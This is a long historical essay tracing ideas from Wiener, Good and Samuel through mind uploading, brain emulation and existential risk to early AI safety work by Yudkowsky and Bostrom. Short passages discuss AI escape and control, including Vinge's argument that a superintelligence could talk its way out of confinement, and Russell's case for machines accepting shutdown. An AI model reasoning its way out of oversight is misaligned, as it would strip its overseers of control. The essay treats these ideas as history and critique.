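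Many cyberneticians believed something close to the view that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) had analysed people and machines in the same terms and reported no difference in kind between them. Arthur Samuel's point that machines have no will is a good reply to Norbert Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, but Wiener's example of a factory told to make as many bottles as possible doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The factory follows its owner's instruction exactly, and the damage comes from what the owner left out. Samuel's account allows for this, because such an instruction can produce what he called subsidiary intentions, including ones the owner would never have approved. His own checkers program had also found better weights for scoring positions than he had given it, even though he had written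 every rule.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's view of the dangers an "almost paranoid obsession" and said his fears had proved largely unjustified. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not caused the disasters Wiener described. But few of them could learn, and people had not let them make decisions that no one could understand or reverse, so this record is little evidence about the case that worried him.

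### Good's argument step by step

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, and both belonged to the Ratio Club. He had already described machines that design better machines in a 1959 lecture, where he said it would be important to give them the aim of serving human beings. The best-known version of the argument is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With one unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

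1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human could.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself. (Good did not spell this out.)
5. Each better machine could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
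6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good assumed that such a machine was possible and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was too optimistic about the date, but his argument concerns what would happen once the machine was built, so the error does not affect it.

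Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, but thousands of engineers in many companies contribute to the design of a modern computer. A machine that beat each of them individually might still design worse computers than all of them together. This would probably delay the self-improvement Good predicted rather than prevent it, because people could run many copies of the machine and have them cooperate.

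The argument also assumes that better designs exist and that finding them does not become too difficult. The first ultraintelligent machine might be close to a physical limit, or each improvement might take so much more work than the last that progress slows. Even a brilliant designer may have to wait for factories to make new parts and for experiments to finish. Good's word "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. He gave sound reasons to think that machines could improve themselves, but no argument about how fast they would improve.

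Most of his paper is about how the brain might store meaning and memories, because he thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. He also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", doing very many operations at once. That was a good guess, since engineers now train large AI models on thousands of chips working in parallel.

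organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* cuts off Good's sentence about the last invention before the condition that the machine be docile. The shortened quotation makes Good seem to promise that people can stop working on the problem once the machine exists. But the condition means that someone must already have made the first machine docile, since people cannot safely rely on a machine that is not docile for advice on how to control it. Good did not explain how to make it docile.

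Despite this risk, I. J. Good favoured building the machine. He opened his paper, written at the height of the Cold War, by stating that human survival depends on "the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". In 1998, in notes about himself in the third person, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

Good remarked that people seldom made "this point" outside science fiction. He may have meant the intelligence explosion, the problem of control or both. The remark shows that he knew of fictional versions, but he named none there, so it is not evidence that he learned the argument from a particular story.

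### What the growth equation adds

Later writers have expressed the intelligence explosion as an equation. Good wrote no such equation, and his argument leaves open which version would be right. A common form is

*dI/dt* = *k* · *I*ᵖ

Here *I* is the machine's intelligence, *t* is time in years and *dI/dt* is the rate at which intelligence grows. The constant *k* scales that rate, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further progress. Each time *I* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2ᵖ, so the rate doubles if *p* is 1 and quadruples if *p* is 2. If *p* is 0.5, the rate rises by only about 41 per cent, because improvements become harder to find almost as fast as the machine gets better at finding them.

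Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. If *p* is 0.5, then *I* = (1 + *t*/2)², which reaches 36 after ten years. If *p* is 1, then *I* = *eᵗ*, which reaches about 22,000 in the same time. If *p* is 2, then *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches one year. The result is sensitive to small changes in *p* near 1.

| *p* | *I* after 1 year | *I* after 5 years | *I* after 10 years |
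|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | no finite value |
| 2 | no finite value | – | – |

After one year, the results for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are so close that ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference. After ten years, the machine with a value of 0.9 has improved about a thousandfold and the machine with a value of 1 about 22,000-fold, while the equation no longer gives a finite intelligence for the machine with a value of 1.1. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation would stop applying before then, when the machine ran short of energy, materials or useful ideas.

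Whether there is an explosion in the strict sense depends entirely on *p*, while *k* affects only the timing. If *k* were 0.1, everything would take ten times as long, but growth would still run away with *p* above 1 and still slow in relative terms with *p* below 1.

The value of *p* also depends on what *I* measures. For the same machine, *p* is 1 if *I* is a quantity that grows exponentially, but 0 if *I* is the logarithm of that quantity, which grows linearly. An estimate of *p* therefore means little unless *I* is a definite quantity, such as the speed at which a machine completes research tasks. The equation cannot supply that estimate, which has to come from studies of real systems, including the measurements of 2026.

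### From Good and Wiener to AI safety

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the essay that did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity. He quoted Good's argument and Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, but observed that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress rather than superhuman intelligence. Vinge had already written about such intelligence in a 1983 magazine article, so his citations do not prove that he learned the idea from Good.

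The record is clearer for writers who came after Vinge. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 proposal of an intelligence explosion and then cites Vinge for the later name "singularity". They wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found, and described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. Nick Bostrom quoted the same passage by Good in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

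*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a history written from within the field, lists early statements of its main ideas, including Turing's 1951 talk and Good's 1959 lecture. Such a list can make a field look more continuous than it was, because it includes anyone who said something similar, whether or not later researchers had read them. The connection is clearer for Turing and Good than for most, since they knew each other and later writers built directly on Good's argument.

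The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the clearest link to Wiener. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he quoted Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine and treated the mismatch it describes as a central problem of AI. Russell had worked on AI for decades by then, and the citation does not show that he first learned of the problem from Wiener's article. But he applied the sentence to the same problem Wiener had described, so he was not citing it only for Wiener's prestige.

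This is the best documented line of influence in this history. The people in it worked together, belonged to the same club or cited one another in print, and the later ones took up specific arguments from the earlier ones. No comparable evidence connects Fedorov's common task with Good's argument.

Russell responded to Wiener by proposing that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, rather than be given a fixed purpose. If someone moves to switch the machine off, it should treat this as evidence that it is wrong about what they want, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown.

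## From raising the dead to copying minds, 1950 to today

Norbert Wiener, whose warning about machine goals Stuart Russell took up, also argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that someone remains the same person over time because the arrangement of their body persists as its matter is replaced. Food and air constantly turn into flesh while older material leaves the body, so he thought a body was more like a flame than a stone.

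Wiener concluded that a human being could in principle travel by telegraph. An operator would scan the traveller's body and transmit the description, and someone at the other end would rebuild the body from local material. Wiener expected the scan to destroy tissue as it went and recognised that keeping the organism alive would be hard, but he regarded these as technical difficulties. He used the example to argue that there is no absolute difference between moving a thing and sending a message.

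### Matter and pattern

Fedorov's plan needed the original particles of each dead ancestor. On Wiener's theory, any suitable matter will do if it is arranged in the person's pattern, so nobody has to search space for an ancestor's atoms or decide who gets an atom that belonged to several people in turn. But the person can't be brought back if the pattern is lost when the brain decays.

The two theories also seem to differ about copies, since a builder can use one description twice but one set of atoms only once. In 1978, however, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen pointed out that rebuilding people from their atoms could also produce two versions of the same person. A man of seventy shares few atoms with the boy he was at ten, so someone who collected both sets could assemble the boy and the old man side by side. Fedorov would have needed a rule about which atoms count, such as those in the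 body at death.

No known record shows that Wiener had read Fedorov. He might have heard of Fedorov through his father Leo, who taught Slavic languages at Harvard and translated Tolstoy, who had known Fedorov. But Wiener's argument rests on metabolism and communication engineering, and he did not share Fedorov's aim of raising the dead.

### Cybernetic immortality in Kyiv and New York

The two theories may have met before the 1990s, most likely among Soviet cyberneticians. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov founded the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv in 1962 and designed a computer network to run the Soviet economy, which the leadership never built. In 1975 he published a popular article, "The Race for Spiritual Immortality". *The Great Accelerator* (Radynski, 2017) describes an interview from the late 1970s in which Glushkov spoke of a new technique for recording the brain's electrical currents.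 He believed it would lead to a cybernetic version of the human being and so to immortality.

Reynolds (2017) goes further in *The Soviet web*, writing that Glushkov expected to upload personalities to a supercomputer and was captivated by the "Russian cosmist desire for a kind of synthetic immortality". He gives no source for the cosmist part. He says the same desire captivated the engineers who led the Soviet space programme, but Siddiqi found no hint of such a motive in the memoirs of the programme's veterans. Glushkov's interest in machine immortality is well documented, but there isn't good evidence that it came from Fedorov.

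Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist, emigrated from the Soviet Union in 1977 after years as a dissident and settled in New York. In October 1989 he and the American systems scientist Cliff Joslyn wrote *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, a short programme available on the Principia Cybernetica Web. They described a human being as "a certain form of organization of matter", which could survive a partial and perhaps a complete change of material.

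Turchin and Joslyn based their case for immortality on evolution. Natural selection acts on genes through the bodies that carry them, so old bodies have to die to make room for new ones. Turchin and Joslyn held that change now comes mostly from human thought, which makes each brain a source of new ideas and its death "an evolutionary absurdity". At most, this shows that human death is no longer necessary for evolution, not that anyone ought to serve evolution. People who never died might also get in the way of new ideas.

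Turchin and Joslyn expected some people to become immortal by connecting their nervous systems directly and forming "human super-beings". Joining would be voluntary, and probably only a small part of humanity would do it. The rest would live on as "human plankton" while the super-beings took control of the universe.

The Manifesto names no individual thinkers, so Fedorov's absence proves little, and its content is better evidence. Unlike Fedorov, Turchin and Joslyn proposed nothing for the dead and expected to leave most of the living behind. The linked brains and divided humanity they described are much closer to what Bernal had imagined in 1929.

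Turchin worked in Moscow in the 1970s, when Soviet writers were starting to discuss Fedorov again, so he could easily have learned about Fedorov's ideas. He is therefore the most plausible link from cosmism to uploading, but the opportunity alone doesn't establish that Fedorov influenced him.

Turchin and Joslyn began a later text, *Cybernetic Immortality*, with Francis Heylighen in 1993 for the Principia Cybernetica Web. It uses the word "uploading" and proposes a gentler method. A computer would work with someone so closely that it learned to anticipate their every reaction, and it would carry on after their body died. The text does not name Fedorov either. Much later, Dmitry Itskov, founder of the 2045 Initiative, did link cybernetic immortality to Fedorov.

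### Moravec's surgeon and Tipler's last computer

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known uploading procedure in *Mind Children* (1988). The patient stays awake, and a robot surgeon works down through the brain.

1. The surgeon's hand, which is covered in microscopic instruments, scans the top few millimetres of the brain and records the signals passing among the neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer, feeds it the same inputs as the real tissue, and adjusts it until the outputs match.
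3. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient can press and release it until satisfied that nothing feels different.
4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything.
5. The hand sinks to the next layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty.
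6. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the program wakes up in a robot body.

Moravec held that a person is the process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly". He also gave the patient a way to check that gradual replacement preserves consciousness, which Bernal had only asserted. The check is weaker than it looks because, if the program's outputs match those of the brain tissue it replaces, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, and the patient will report no difference whatever has happened to the experience.

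In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a better reason to think conscious experience would survive. If it faded during the operation, at some stage the person would reason normally yet be badly wrong about their own feelings, which he found very hard to believe. Many philosophers agree, but no simple test can confirm it.

Some supporters of cybernetic immortality share the worry. The Russian philosopher David Dubrovsky argued in *Кибернетическое бессмертие* ("Cybernetic Immortality") that different materials can carry out the same functions, so a mind does not need a biological brain. But he criticised the engineer Alexander Bolonkin, who predicted in 1998 that people would become immortal by 2020 by copying the brain's information onto a chip. Dubrovsky replied that printing the same information in a book would not make the book a person. On his view, the new system would have to organise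 itself in the way that produces subjective experience, and nobody yet knows what that requires.

Moravec also imagined enormous simulators that would reconstruct the Earth's past in atomic detail and bring back its dead. Fedorov had the same goal, but Moravec's method was to recreate the patterns that made up the dead rather than gather their original particles. No known evidence shows that Moravec took the idea from Fedorov.

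The physicist Frank Tipler made resurrection the centre of a theory of the universe in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. By then, intelligent life would have spread everywhere, and it would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply more and more energy as the end approached, allowing a computer to run ever faster. If its first operation took one second and each later one took half as long as the last, it would complete infinitely many operations within two seconds, and the minds inside it would experience a life without end.

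Tipler did not need any records of the dead. He calculated that a human being has at most 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ possible physical states, which is a finite number. A computer with no limit on its operations could therefore simulate every possible person, including everyone who ever lived. It would also produce countless versions of each person with false memories, and the method provides no way to identify the true one. But someone who believes that a person is only a pattern has to accept that the right simulation would be that person, even if no information had passed from the original to the simulation.

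In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If that continues, the universe will never collapse and Tipler's computer will never exist. Tipler replied that future life could reverse the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter on a huge scale, through a process that nobody has observed. Galaxy surveys published in 2024 and 2025 provided hints that the force behind the acceleration may be weakening, but that alone would not make the universe collapse.

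Among the thinkers connected with cosmism, one, Teilhard de Chardin, is a documented influence on Tipler's theory. Tipler took the name Omega Point, his term for the final state, from him.

### Two people with one past

In the 1950s the British philosopher Bernard Williams turned a worry like Bulgakov's, that a rebuilt person is only a second copy, into a strict argument. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories and character of Guy Fawkes. This does not show that Fawkes has come back, because the same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert on the same morning, and they could not both be Fawkes.

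To apply the argument to uploading, suppose that a technician scans Anna, destroys her body and runs her pattern in two robots, one in Paris and one in Tokyo.

1. If having Anna's pattern is enough to be Anna, then the Paris robot is Anna and so is the Tokyo robot.
2. If each of them is the same person as Anna, they are the same person as each other.
3. But they are two people, since one can be in pain while the other is asleep.
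4. So having Anna's pattern is not enough to be Anna.

Moravec's gradual surgery has the same problem. It leaves no original patient alongside the copy, but it produces a program that anyone can run more than once.

Some philosophers think that personal identity consists in psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits. They can reply that the chain must not branch. Anna would then survive if one robot woke up, but not if two did. This condition removes the contradiction, but it also means that whether the woman in Paris is Anna depends on whether somebody in Tokyo pressed a switch, which seems to have nothing to do with her.

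In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit agreed that Anna would be neither robot but denied that this mattered. He argued that if one robot waking up would have been as good for her as ordinary survival, a second one waking up could not make the outcome a failure. He concluded that people have reason to care about psychological continuity, and that "identity" is just their name for it when there is one successor.

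Parfit tested this on a harder case, in which a scanner on Earth sends his pattern to Mars but leaves him alive with a damaged heart. The man on Earth can talk to his replica by video link and expects to die within days. Parfit thought the man should regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in that position would probably still be afraid, and Parfit admitted that he sometimes found his own view hard to believe.

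The argument from two copies refutes the simple claim that a person is a pattern. But Parfit's reply shows that copying might still preserve much of what people want from survival, and a dying person might reasonably accept that. The reply would have helped Fedorov less, because he believed that sons had a duty to restore life to their own fathers, which is hard to fulfil by creating other men who resemble them.

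### How much of a brain anyone has copied

Uploading requires a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and a model that makes the wiring work. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress on both in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They distinguish a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal causes. The table shows progress as of September 2025, with rounded neuron counts.

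| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | Some basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole adult brain, in both sexes | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | Eye control and swimming in response to moving scenery |
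| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Detailed pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | No individual's behaviour |

The fly model is the most impressive. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the review, led a 2024 study that built a very simple model of every neuron in a fly's brain from the connectome and the chemical each neuron releases. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. About nine in ten of the predictions the team could test experimentally were right. But these predictions covered short chains from a stimulus to a response, and the model did not simulate learning or hunger.

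Research on the worm C. elegans gives reason not to expect too much from wiring alone. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, and almost forty years later their models still reproduced only some of its behaviour. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but little about how strongly they affect one another or how hormones and other chemicals change their activity. There is also no agreed test of how good an emulation is.

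To fill these gaps, researchers need recordings from living brains, and no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's nervous system. They last minutes or hours and are usually too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect comparable recordings of a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines activity in small animals and applying them to larger ones, which will work only if the same rules hold in both.

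The human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a brain, so a complete map would need some 1.4 million pieces of that size. Researchers had identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104. The images for a whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Mapping the zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. AI programs have cut the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so the cost should keep falling.

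Researchers have shown that computers can handle networks almost as large as the human brain's by running them on clusters of graphics processors. The networks did not copy any particular person's wiring, so they could not have contained anyone's memories.

Wiener was right that scanning would be destructive. Current methods require researchers to fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. If these methods ever lead to a human emulation, the first person to wake up in a computer will already have died, which is closer to Fedorov's resurrection than to Moravec's transfer of a conscious patient.

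### Rebuilding the dead from their data

Most of the dead left no preserved brain to scan. The Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin (not to be confused with Valentin) proposes to reconstruct people from the traces they leave behind. *Digital Immortality* calls this plan C, a fallback if life extension (plan A) and cryonics (plan B, freezing the body after death) both fail. People would collect data about themselves now, and a future superintelligent AI would use it to build a model of each person. The data would include constant recordings, test results and written self-descriptions, but Turchin recommends making art as the best source.

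He follows his own advice. He told Vice that he regularly uploads recordings of his life and never plays them back. He has also buried a can in the Russian countryside containing a sample of his DNA and some of the recordings, on discs meant to last a thousand years.

Fedorov had looked for information about the dead in heredity, which preserves no memories, so a diary is an improvement. But even a record of everything a person said would hold far less information than a brain. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for sixty years produces about 350 million words, or 3.5 billion bits at ten bits a word. A human brain has at least 100 trillion connections, and storing just one bit for each would take nearly 30,000 times as much. An AI could fill in a great deal from general knowledge about people, and many connections may not matter to personality. But whatever was peculiar to the person and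 never showed in their words or actions would be lost.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on someone's diary as their example of a simulation that is not an emulation. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The same applies to the computer that Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen expected to carry on after its user's death. A grieving family might not notice the difference, so their satisfaction would be poor evidence that the dead person had come back.

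Fedorov does have acknowledged followers among people who hope for technological resurrection. In Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025), the Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco calls Fedorov the originator of the concept and says that he himself was very strongly influenced by the Russian cosmists. Prisco read about Fedorov for decades before reading Fedorov's own words, in a French translation. He finds Fedorov's practical methods naive but keeps the goal and the belief that it is part of God's plan.

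A plan based on recordings cannot help the peasants whose famines moved Fedorov to write, since most of them left hardly any record. Alexey Turchin has listed more speculative methods for such people. In one, a galaxy-sized superintelligence would simulate all possible people, as in Tipler's scheme, but without requiring the universe to collapse.

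## Transhumanism, existential risk and the start of AI safety, 1955–2014

Every plan for technological resurrection needs living people, or at least working machines, to carry it out. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell warned the press in London that a nuclear war might leave nobody alive. Albert Einstein, who had died in April, and nine other scientists had signed the statement with him. Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) says that a hydrogen bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and that its radioactive dust would spread much further than the blast. The signatories feared that a war with many such bombs would bring "universal death".

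The signatories counted the loss of London, New York and Moscow among the "minor disasters" of such a war, because the world might recover from it within a few centuries. They distinguished recoverable catastrophes from unrecoverable ones, as later writers on existential risk would. But they asked readers to fear for themselves, their children and their grandchildren, and said very little about people who might live long afterwards. The statement led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed such dangers from 1957 onwards. According to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, the conferences were among the statement's most lasting results.

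### Apocalypse and extinction

People had predicted the end of the world for thousands of years before 1955, but Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, argued that most of them were not imagining human extinction. A religious apocalypse has a moral meaning and something of value outlasts it, whether in heaven, in the gods or in a new creation, whereas after extinction the universe carries on without humans. Moynihan thinks the idea of extinction was unavailable until a few centuries ago. Even Lucretius, who wrote of humankind perishing, expected nature to eventually replace whatever it lost.

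In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) credited the change to three sciences. Geology revealed past catastrophes, demography led people to see humanity as a single population, and probability theory let them estimate the likelihood of dangers that had never occurred. In 1773, for example, Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting the Earth. Moynihan also found an early Russian case in Prince Vladimir Odoevsky, who in 1844, reacting to Malthus, imagined that humans would exhaust their resources and then deliberately blow themselves up.

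The 1955 statement is a good test of Moynihan's distinction because it ends by offering a choice between "universal death" and "a new Paradise". Although "Paradise" is a religious word, the statement describes a physical cause of death and offers no life after it, so by Moynihan's criteria it is about extinction.

Fedorov is harder to classify. Moynihan lists him with Tsiolkovsky as the first to see that humans would have to leave the Earth to survive. But Fedorov also expected God to raise the dead if people did not, so in his view human failure could never leave the universe empty. Moynihan's distinction between ideas is sound, but it is less useful for classifying people, who can hold both.

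It also concerns what people fear rather than what they hope for. A writer in The Latecomer argued that modern secular movements inherited from Christianity the expectation of a paradise on Earth. Someone could have inherited that expectation and still think of extinction exactly as Moynihan describes. The essay's evidence is mostly resemblance, though, and there is an important difference, because Christians believe God has settled how history ends, whereas anyone trying to reduce a risk has to believe the outcome is still open.

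*Elites Against Extinction*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objects that Moynihan's book *X-Risk* never uses the word "eugenics" and calls the omission intentional. The omission does not prove intent, but it is a weakness. Moynihan credits Haldane and Bernal with the first coherent account of humanity's long-term potential and the risks to it, and Haldane had promoted eugenics. So had the geneticist Hermann Muller, who signed the 1955 statement. The review also notes Moynihan's ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he was working in 2021, according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. He was writing the prehistory of his colleagues' field, so readers have some reason to check his choice of forerunners.

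### Why the last one per cent might matter most

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) gave a reason for treating extinction as a special kind of disaster. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more.

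Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Survivors could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole period were a day, he wrote, civilisation so far would have lasted a fraction of a second. He expected classical utilitarians to agree, because extinction would prevent so much happiness. He also expected agreement from those who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements would still be to come. The second reason depends on a confidence in progress much like Condorcet's.

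Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, the 80 per cent catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two differences was greater. The table gives the share who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent, as Parfit would have.

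| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| The future would be long and extremely good | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. They seem to focus on the immediate deaths, and many change their answer when they consider the future. But the last version told them that the future would be wonderful, which is one of the things anyone relying on the utilitarian argument has to show.

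The philosopher John Leslie devoted *The End of the World* (1996) to the subject. He surveyed threats ranging from disease to physics experiments and put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. He relied partly on the Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. Suppose the total number of humans who ever live will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely. About 117 billion have been born so far. If a person alive today is equally likely to be any of the humans who ever live, the chance of their having their exact place in the birth order is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. The first chance is a thousand times greater, so the odds in favour of the smaller total rise from even to a thousand to one.

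The usual objection is that a larger humanity also gives any one person more chances to exist. If people should count their own existence as evidence for a larger total, this favours the 200 trillion by the same factor of a thousand, and the two effects cancel. Philosophers still disagree about this. Leslie's influence is well documented, because Nick Bostrom cited the book several times when he defined existential risk and referred readers to it for the ethics of extinction.

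### From freezers to a mailing list

Many of the people who later organised research on existential risk came from groups whose members wanted to live much longer. Bostrom (2005), who belonged to these circles, traced their main figures. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962), the American physics teacher Robert Ettinger argued that chemical activity stops at a low enough temperature, so doctors could freeze the dead until medicine could repair them. He said he got the idea from a 1931 magazine story by Neil R. Jones, in which a professor has his corpse sent into orbit and aliens revive him millions of years later. Two early cryonics companies went bankrupt and let their patients thaw.

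The Iranian-American writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who had taught future studies in New York in the 1960s, renamed himself FM-2030 after the year he would turn 100. His 1989 book *Are You a Transhuman?* described signs that someone was on the way to becoming posthuman, including artificial body parts, frequent travel and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom complained that FM-2030 never explained why these traits brought anyone closer to posthumanity. FM-2030 died in 2000, and the cryonics organisation Alcor froze his body.

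The Extropians brought such enthusiasts together. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California and changed his name from O'Connor, started *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with him in 1992. Their principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", the libertarian idea that society needs no central direction. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

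The institute's email list mattered more than its principles. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson, the future neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the cryptographer Hal Finney argued there about uploading, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky also took part. Their shared membership explains how they could all know the same arguments before those arguments appeared in journals, but it does not prove who gave an idea to whom.

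In 1993 Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored conference that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. No machine with superhuman intelligence existed when the thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence locked up. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Given years of its own time, the prisoner could surely find some helpful-sounding advice that would set it free. The comparison is persuasive if a machine has the goal of escaping, but Vinge, like Butler and Turing before him, did not explain why it would have that goal.

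### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, recalled that a single page in a 1987 collection of Vinge's stories had decided his career when he was a teenager. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an online essay he first wrote in 1996, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He was angry that about 150,000 people were dying every day and thought superintelligence was the way to end this. In 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to build a superintelligence.

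In autobiographical posts from 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he had thought this safe. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Either some things are really right or nothing is.
2. If some things are right, a superintelligence will discover them better than any human could, and will do them.
3. If nothing is right, nothing the machine does can be wrong.
4. People therefore have no moral reason to delay it.

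By his own account, he rejected this in stages. Around 2000 he began to design safeguards, although he still expected them to be unnecessary. The institute published the result, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. Over the next two years or so, he came to see a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever its goals specify. It might understand human morality perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict what people would do. He concluded that his earlier plan could have killed everyone if it had succeeded, and that people had to solve the problem of a machine's goals before building it.

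In these posts, Yudkowsky recalls his own mistakes to teach others how to reason, so he may have made the change look tidier than it was. But the 1996 essay and the 2001 design show the same change. By 2004, as Bostrom describes, Yudkowsky was arguing that simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would have deadly unintended consequences. He proposed instead that a superintelligence should work out what people would decide if they were better informed and understood themselves better.

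Yudkowsky at first assumed, as Enlightenment writers often had, that greater intelligence brings better values. His view resembles Godwin's confidence that the growth of knowledge would make people good enough to live without government, though no known evidence shows that he took it from Godwin. His work on AI safety began when he gave up this assumption.

### Bostrom's definition

The idea of existential risk also took shape among enthusiasts for new technology. Bostrom explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that his paper on the subject grew out of a talk he gave at a gathering of the Foresight Institute. The engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute in 1986 to prepare the world for machines that build things atom by atom.

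*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because it would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom thought humans had faced almost no such risks before the twentieth century, apart from asteroids and comets. The first man-made one was the test of the atomic bomb in 1945, since some of the bomb's builders had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Ignition was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, and Bostrom argued that people have to act on the risks as they appear at the time.

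Bostrom described a "badly programmed superintelligence" as one way the world could end. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. Wiener's example of the bottle factory had raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

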